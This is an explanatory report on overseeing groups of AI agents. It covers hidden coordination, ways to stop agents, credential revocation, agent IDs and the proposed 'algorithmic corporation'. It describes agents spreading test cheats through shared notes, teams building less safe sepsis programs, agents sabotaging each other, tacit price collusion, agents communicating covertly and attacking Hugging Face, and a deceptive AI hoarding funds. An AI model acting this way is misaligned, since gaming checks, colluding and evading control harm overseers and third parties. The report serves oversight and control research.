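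The results may not carry over to every model. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The first cheat was also planted in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The cheating did not always last, either. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, and when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, seeing a cheat earlier made little difference (39 percent against 32). That is weaker than the effect at OpenAI, where one agent's notes shaped the work of hundreds of others.

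### Faults that belong to no single agent

A declared team can also behave differently from its members. An earlier study on Anthropic's alignment blog found that teams of agents reach more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent does. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average came to $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

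One experiment compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders in a shared workspace. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the coders had no direct contact with each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

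Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. However, a language model judged the behaviours from the transcripts, and it had already been given the number of patients each program missed. The behaviours also explained much less in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation.

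An overseer who reviewed the coders one at a time might have found nothing wrong, because each had written its part as instructed. The failure appeared only when somebody ran the whole program. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the models came from Anthropic, so other developers' models might respond differently.

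Appointing a safety lead requires knowing that the team exists. Nobody could have appointed one for the 1,200 agents at OpenAI, whose own coordinators were organising the misconduct.

### Agents that only look like a group

If overseers start searching for undeclared groups, they will also find some that aren't real. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments include several ways such a search can mislead them.

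Identical agents often do the same thing independently. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same game-building project at once, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. A monitor that grouped agents by behaviour, as Stackdriver's software groups machines by their use of memory and disk, could misclassify this as coordination. Anderson treats such correlated failures as a danger in their own right, because one trigger can affect many agents at once. Cutting the connections between agents may stop a conspiracy, but it doesn't fix a weakness that every copy has, so correlated failures need a different response.

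Agents that use the same store may also be rivals. In another experiment, Anthropic had three agents rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. It ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. The agents reached a truce in 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or didn't end. A log of reads and writes would link the three agents from the beginning, but someone would have to read the files to tell whether the agents were fighting or had made peace.

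The opposite mistake is to assume that a declared team works together. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, with a shared forum and code repository. In the teams that ran on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, the typical agent hardly touched files that others had written. An operator would have labeled 80 of these agents a team, although they mostly worked in parallel.

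Some groups would be very hard to detect in any access log. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still used the public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Every seller has to read that list, so the log would look the same whether or not the agents were colluding.

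### The cost of a false link

Even a small error rate can ruin a map of groups. Suppose that a monitor draws a link between two agents whenever one reads something the other wrote, and that it wrongly links 0.1 percent of unrelated pairs. For n agents and an error rate of p, the average number of false links per agent is:

false links per agent = (n − 1) × p

If a monitor mistakenly links one in every 1,000 unrelated pairs of agents, each agent in a population of 10,000 will have about 10 false links on average. If false links fall at random, an average above one is enough to connect a large share of the agents into a single group, and an average of 10 will connect nearly all of them. To keep the average below one, the monitor must mistakenly link fewer than about one unrelated pair in 10,000.

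A package server could easily exceed that rate. If it keeps a copy of whatever an agent downloads, two agents that install the same library may appear to have exchanged something. One solution is to link two agents only when traffic goes in both directions. If errors in the two directions are independent, the error rate falls to one in a million and the average to 0.01 false links per agent. But this rule would miss agents that only read, and in Vaid's experiments reading was enough to spread the cheating.

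Real groups cause a related problem because their members don't all do the same things. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face. They did communicate when they were supposed to be isolated, but an investigator who treated the board as one agent would also wrongly blame them for the break-in.

### Is communication the problem?

OpenAI argues that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". It trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, which it considers necessary for doing large tasks quickly. The problem in July was that agents with independent tasks found a channel nobody had provided. OpenAI believes that training with the official tool probably contributed, because the models learned that working with other agents is useful. During one of the research model's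 training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

Anthropic's results suggest that communication between agents can be useful. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, though the forum group used about four times as much text. Roughly half of the flaws the forum group found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the remaining places, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a company that banned communication would have missed most of what the forum group found.

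OpenAI now plans to escalate cases of "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination". It is also extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Such monitoring could catch the members of a group individually, without first identifying the group. But the estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what to look for.

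If agents are sometimes allowed to communicate, an overseer needs a way to tell authorised communication from the rest. An overseer can't realistically list every group in advance when agents can form new ones within hours. It may be easier to specify which stores each type of agent may use to leave information for others. For example, test agents might be allowed to read packages from a server but not to leave messages there. Under that rule, the note of 12 May would have counted as a violation while only one agent was involved. The rule would not have helped with the sellers in the pricing game, who needed only a public list of prices.

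## Stopping an agent and tracing it across organisations

An overseer who finds a misbehaving agent usually has to stop it before working out what went wrong. Ending the agent's instance may achieve nothing, because an auto-scaler keeps a set number of machines running and will start a replacement. The replacement has the same program, settings and permissions, so the same fault may recur.

AI agents can also resume in other ways. Carlini's loops started a new session whenever one ended, and Anthropic's hosted service can replace a container or harness that fails, so stopping a session, container or harness may only cause a new one to start. A sibling agent can take over the task, as when an agent in the July 2026 incident handed its research to one with a larger budget. Saved memory can preserve the fault, because if an agent has copied a web page's hidden instructions into its notes, its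 replacement will read them too.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes the opposite problem, in which someone stops a lead agent but its helpers keep running with nobody in charge. The institute recommends that a lead pass the stop signal on to its helpers, that every agent have a time limit, and that the platform cap how many helpers can run at once. A crashed lead can't pass on the signal, so the time limit is more dependable, as long as software outside the agent enforces it.

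### Four ways to stop an agent

Suppose a company's auto-scaler keeps ten billing agents running. Each starts helpers through a separate service, and all of them look up bank details in a shared supplier file. One of the ten begins paying the wrong accounts.

| Action | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| End the instance | The faulty agent | Its helpers, the other nine agents, and a replacement with the same saved notes |
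| Set the desired number to zero | All ten agents, without replacements | Helpers that the auto-scaler did not start |
| Revoke credentials down the lineage | Access to the bank for the faulty agent and its helpers, once the bank refuses the old credentials | The programs themselves, which can still use local files and public websites |
| Freeze the supplier file | Changes to the file, and new lookups if the freeze covers reading | Every agent, including any that has already read a wrong account number |

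The company would probably need more than one of these. It should revoke the bank credentials first because money is leaving. If it then wants to shut down the whole group, it should set the desired number of instances to zero before ending them one by one, and suspend the scaling rules so that high demand doesn't raise the number again. It should also copy the agents' files before deleting the machines, or it will lose evidence of what went wrong.

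Operators can also stop agents by cutting off their access to the model. In the Fermat run, every request to the model went through one gateway, so closing it would have kept all 1,000 agents from choosing another step, even if the operators had no list of them. Commands already running in the sandboxes would have continued until they finished. This method fails if an agent can reach a model some other way.

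### How long a revoked chain can last

Revoking a credential has no effect until services stop accepting it. Suppose tokens last 15 minutes and services read a token's expiry time but never check with the issuer whether it is still valid. Maria's assistant receives a new token at 10:00, and her company immediately bars the assistant from getting another. The existing token still works until 10:15, so the assistant can start a helper in that time, and the helper can start one of its own.

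If a child's token can't outlive its parent's, it expires after 15 minutes or when the parent's token expires, whichever comes first. The whole chain therefore loses access by 10:15. If each level can instead issue a fresh 15-minute token, the assistant can start a helper just before 10:15, and that helper can start another just before 10:30.

| | Latest expiry if limited by the parent | Latest expiry with fresh tokens |
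|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 10:15 | 10:15 |
| Helper | 10:15 | 10:30 |
| Helper's helper | 10:15 | 10:45 |

If each agent gets a fresh token, a chain of agents can last at most the number of levels multiplied by the life of a token. With 15-minute tokens, three levels can last 45 minutes and ten levels can last two and a half hours. Without a limit on levels, the chain can continue indefinitely, because each agent can start a successor just before its own token expires.

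One-minute tokens would cut the 45 minutes to three, but 1,000 agents would then make 1,000 renewal requests a minute instead of about 67. Checking every request with the issuer would cut off access almost at once, but it would slow every request, and a failure at the issuer could stop all the agents. A compromise is to check only before actions such as payments and deletions. The Gradient Institute recommends a fresh check at every privileged action and says a change of permissions should interrupt a task already under way.

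Its example is a purchasing agent that negotiates for several days to buy server hardware. The company mistakenly authorises it to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Because the seller is another company, the buyer can't simply cancel the deal and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

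### The harm from stopping too much

Stopping a whole group is safer if the fault has spread, but it interrupts much more work if the alarm is false. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents in 20 teams of 50, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless agents in each hourly check. That makes one false alarm an hour on average. Each false alarm interrupts one agent if the company stops only the flagged agent, 50 if it stops the team, and all 1,000 if it stops everything. If the company always stopped everything, it would halt its work in about 63 percent of hours (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even if no agent ever misbehaved.

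A sudden stop can also cause mistakes. If an agent has paid a bill but not yet recorded the payment, its replacement may pay again. The Gradient Institute recommends saving checkpoints during long tasks so that an operator can return the agents to an earlier state. Returning to a checkpoint can restore a file, but it can't take back a payment or an email, so the operator still needs a list of the actions the agents took outside the system.

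Freezing a shared store affects people and agents unrelated to the fault. In the billing example, nobody could correct a supplier's details until the freeze ended. Withdrawing the right to make payments is narrower and easier to reverse, so it is often the better first step. The company can stop more agents if the wrong payments continue.

### What a bank or website sees

A bank that receives a payment request from Maria's helper doesn't control the company's auto-scaler or files. It may see an account and a token, but not which agent started the helper or what else that agent started. It can block the account, but another helper started by the same agent could try again with a different one.

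Chan and colleagues propose that agents attach their IDs to such requests, including the links to earlier incidents and related instances. Some details could be visible only to certain readers. For example, a government investigator might be able to see the user's name while a website could not.

In one scenario, an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions and starts flooding discussion forums with spam. Each forum could revoke the agent's API key, but that wouldn't protect the next forum. If the agent showed every forum the same ID, they could all report it to the company running the agent. The company would then receive several complaints about one instance and could shut it down, but this only works if the company responds. The forums could also contact the user, who may have many agents running and pay little attention to any of them.

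In another scenario, a user's agent starts subagents through several AI companies and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with the record of its call, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues note that the police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so the IDs might only save time. The links would also be hard to make reliable. If one company runs the parent agent and another runs the subagent, the second company has to get the parent's ID from somewhere, and an agent involved in a scam has good reason to leave it out. The second company could require a signed ID from the first company before starting the subagent.

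An ID could also carry a certificate from a trusted third party that has read the agent's history and checked that nobody has slipped malicious instructions into it. But the third party would see everything the user had told the agent, and the certificate could be out of date as soon as the agent opened another web page.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, while tools for intervening in an agent's actions or undoing them help even if few companies adopt them. A company with a limited budget should therefore probably make sure it can stop its own agents before it works on identifying them to other organisations.

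### Users who run models themselves

All this assumes that a company runs the agent and can issue its ID. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home has no company to issue one. Chan and colleagues warn that if banks and websites began to require IDs, these users would be locked out or have to switch to a company's service. They suggest a free issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but they leave the details to future work.

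No central issuer of IDs for agents exists, according to the Gradient Institute, and nobody has the authority or funding to create one. Companies can issue IDs to agents on their own platforms but have no incentive to issue them to agents on other platforms. Withdrawing an ID would also be difficult, because no central body is in contact with everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for long-running agents.

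Even if someone issued IDs for self-run agents, those IDs would prove less. The user controls the software and could give one ID to several instances, or request a new ID after each complaint. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 agents each. A website that counted each agent as a separate customer could badly overestimate how many people it was dealing with.

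One remedy is to tie each ID to a verified person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares this to a car's number plate, which official records link to a registered person. To keep the name private, the ID could show only that a real person is responsible, while a trusted intermediary holds the name in case of legal action.

### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein intend it to provide thin identity, by connecting each action to a human, and thick identity, by giving AIs a reason to form units with stable goals.

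The human owner would give a master key to an AI manager. The manager could use it to sign any lawful action for the company, and could issue more limited tokens to other AIs. In the home network example, one copy of Claude might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the spending limit, but wouldn't need to know whether two copies of Claude were the same agent.

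If something went wrong, an investigator could follow the signatures from the token to the master key and then to the owner. The investigator could identify the particular instance only if the manager had given each instance its own token. The A-corp would be liable for anything signed with its keys and couldn't blame a subagent. By default, its owners could lose only what they had invested, but a court could make them pay more if, for example, they had given the A-corp too little money or had ordered the wrongdoing.

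Outsiders would check signatures against a national registry, which would list each A-corp's owners and public keys. It could also list limits, such as a maximum contract value of $10,000 or a date when an agent's authority ends. Web browsers make billions of similar checks every day, so the technology exists. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software, although those usually run on blockchains and A-corps would not need to.

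Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer dealing with registered agents, but don't think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian can't choose which AI-driven car hits them, and a money launderer may prefer an agent that nobody can trace. So they would eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and businesses to check the registration. A milder version would cover only risky areas such as finance and healthcare.

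### Would owning resources make agents stable?

The argument that A-corps would have stable goals starts from the fact that an AI needs computing power to do anything, and usually needs money too. If the A-corp owns both, its manager has good reason to be careful about who else can use them. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one that wants to book a flight to Istanbul and one that wants to book a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the master key, it won't give the other copy control of the money, but it might let it look up cars to the airport.

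Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI, but Arbel and colleagues expect competition to eliminate A-corps whose AIs have conflicting goals, because they will waste their money and run out of computing power. They expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose leading AIs share a set of goals, and expect these to obey the law because fines would leave them with less to spend on those goals.

The first part is plausible for agents that plan ahead, but the second part has several weaknesses. Competition favours A-corps that keep their money, which need not be the law-abiding ones. Suppose a harmful act earns an A-corp $10,000 and the damages are $50,000, but victims trace only 10 percent of such acts. The expected cost is $5,000, so the act is still profitable. Victims would have to trace more than one such act in five to make it unprofitable. If the A-corp has already spent the money and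 has only $2,000 left, a court can take no more than that unless it can make the owner pay.

A human owner could also weaken the effect of competition by adding money to keep a badly run A-corp alive. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could instead withdraw all the money from an A-corp whose AIs had goals of their own. An AI manager that expected this might have little reason to save. An A-corp's behaviour can also change while it remains the same legal unit, for instance if its manager reads a malicious web page or receives a new model.

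The main support for this idea is a comparison with ordinary firms, where founders choose partners they trust and badly run businesses fail. But divided firms can survive for years, and a firm that causes a disaster fails only after the damage is done. To test the idea, researchers could give some groups of agents a budget and control over permissions, and give other groups the same tasks without ownership. They could then compare how consistently each group pursued one aim over many rounds. Varying the fines would show whether the groups also responded to the law.

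Researchers could also test whether AIs resist the closure of their A-corp, because the law would define exactly when it closes. Arbel and colleagues admit that individual instances might still care about their own survival, so AIs that accept the closure of their A-corp might still resist other kinds of shutdown. For now, the paper argues much more convincingly that an A-corp would give victims someone to sue than that it would give the AIs inside it stable goals.

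### What guidance and laws ask for

The Gradient Institute's guidance, published in August 2026, treats companies that have agreed on common rules separately from agents that meet strangers on the open internet. Where there are common rules, it asks for:

- a shared identity system, so that any participant can check whom an agent acts for
- a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each company signs the records of its own agents
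- a duty to report incidents to the other participants
- a joint plan for responding to data leaks
- a cooling-off period before deals become final

A signature doesn't prove that a record is true. If a buyer's log shows an order for 100 servers and the seller's shows 1,000, the signatures prevent either company from quietly changing its figure later, but they don't show which figure is right. To settle that, the seller would need the order itself, signed by the buyer.

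For the open internet, the guidance tells companies to treat unknown agents as potentially hostile and to use voluntary identity standards. It offers no way to stop a fault that spreads across many platforms. No single operator could halt such a fault, and one that tried might have no legal protection if the interruption harmed others. The guidance is not binding, and the Australian government has not committed to following it. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires logs of the full execution chain, but only from companies that choose to be certified.

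Otsuka and colleagues compared rules in five jurisdictions in April 2026, and by their account none requires a separate record for each agent instance. The EU's AI Act includes transparency duties with a start date of August 2026. These can require a company to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but Chan and colleagues note that people may still not know which AI it is. China requires labels on AI-generated content, Japan's AI law imposes no binding obligations, and Singapore has published a governance framework for agents. The United States had no federal law on AI identity, and California's SB 53 leaves open how to attribute an act to one of many instances.

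So probably no law in force at the end of 2026 specifically requires such records, though this is not certain because the comparison is several months old and concentrates on rules about identity. More general laws may still apply to agents. Banks, for instance, must keep payment records for set periods, whether a person or an agent requested the payment. But the bank's record might name only the account, and none of the rules that Otsuka and colleagues list would require Maria's company to record which helper used it.

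### Objections to a registry

The main privacy objection is that a registry would let anyone connect an agent's actions to its owner. Arbel and colleagues reply that the registry could work like a credit card system, in which a shop checks that the card is valid and the bank keeps the customer's details private unless a legal process requires it to reveal them. However, they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and to record changes of ownership publicly. If a shop can see an A-corp's number and look up its owner, the comparison fails, so the registry would have to keep owners' names confidential.

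Making spending limits public would also hurt buyers, because a seller who could see that a buyer's agent may spend up to $10,000 would know how far to push the price. The registry could instead answer only yes or no when a seller asked about a particular amount, but the seller could still find a limit between $0 and $10,000 to the nearest $100 in about seven questions. It would be safer to answer only after the buyer's agent had signed an offer.

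Chan and colleagues worry that advertisers or political groups could use long-lasting IDs to single out a person's assistant and try to influence what it recommends. Services could also rank users by the information in their agents' IDs and unfairly refuse some of them. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting where IDs are required and who can see each of the details they contain. Limiting who sees them reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a service that has seen a detail can pass it on.

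Stolen keys are the most serious security problem. Under the A-corp proposal, anything signed with the master key counts as the company's own act, so a thief could empty its accounts and the company could not dispute the payments as unauthorised. Arbel and colleagues see this as a reason for managers to guard their keys, and note that similar keys already protect bank transfers, but careful managers can still be robbed. Checking the registry at every transaction would let a company cancel a stolen key quickly, but an attack on the registry could then stop every registered agent from trading.

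The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. Such companies could also register wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could refuse unregistered agents access to their markets and to computing power. That would put more pressure on agents that need to buy things than on someone who already owns the computers they need and uses them for fraud.

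An A-corp could also help a deceptive AI collect money legally until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. Seizure works only if a court acts before the AI moves the money. A cooling-off period on large transfers would give the court more time, but it would also delay honest companies' transfers.
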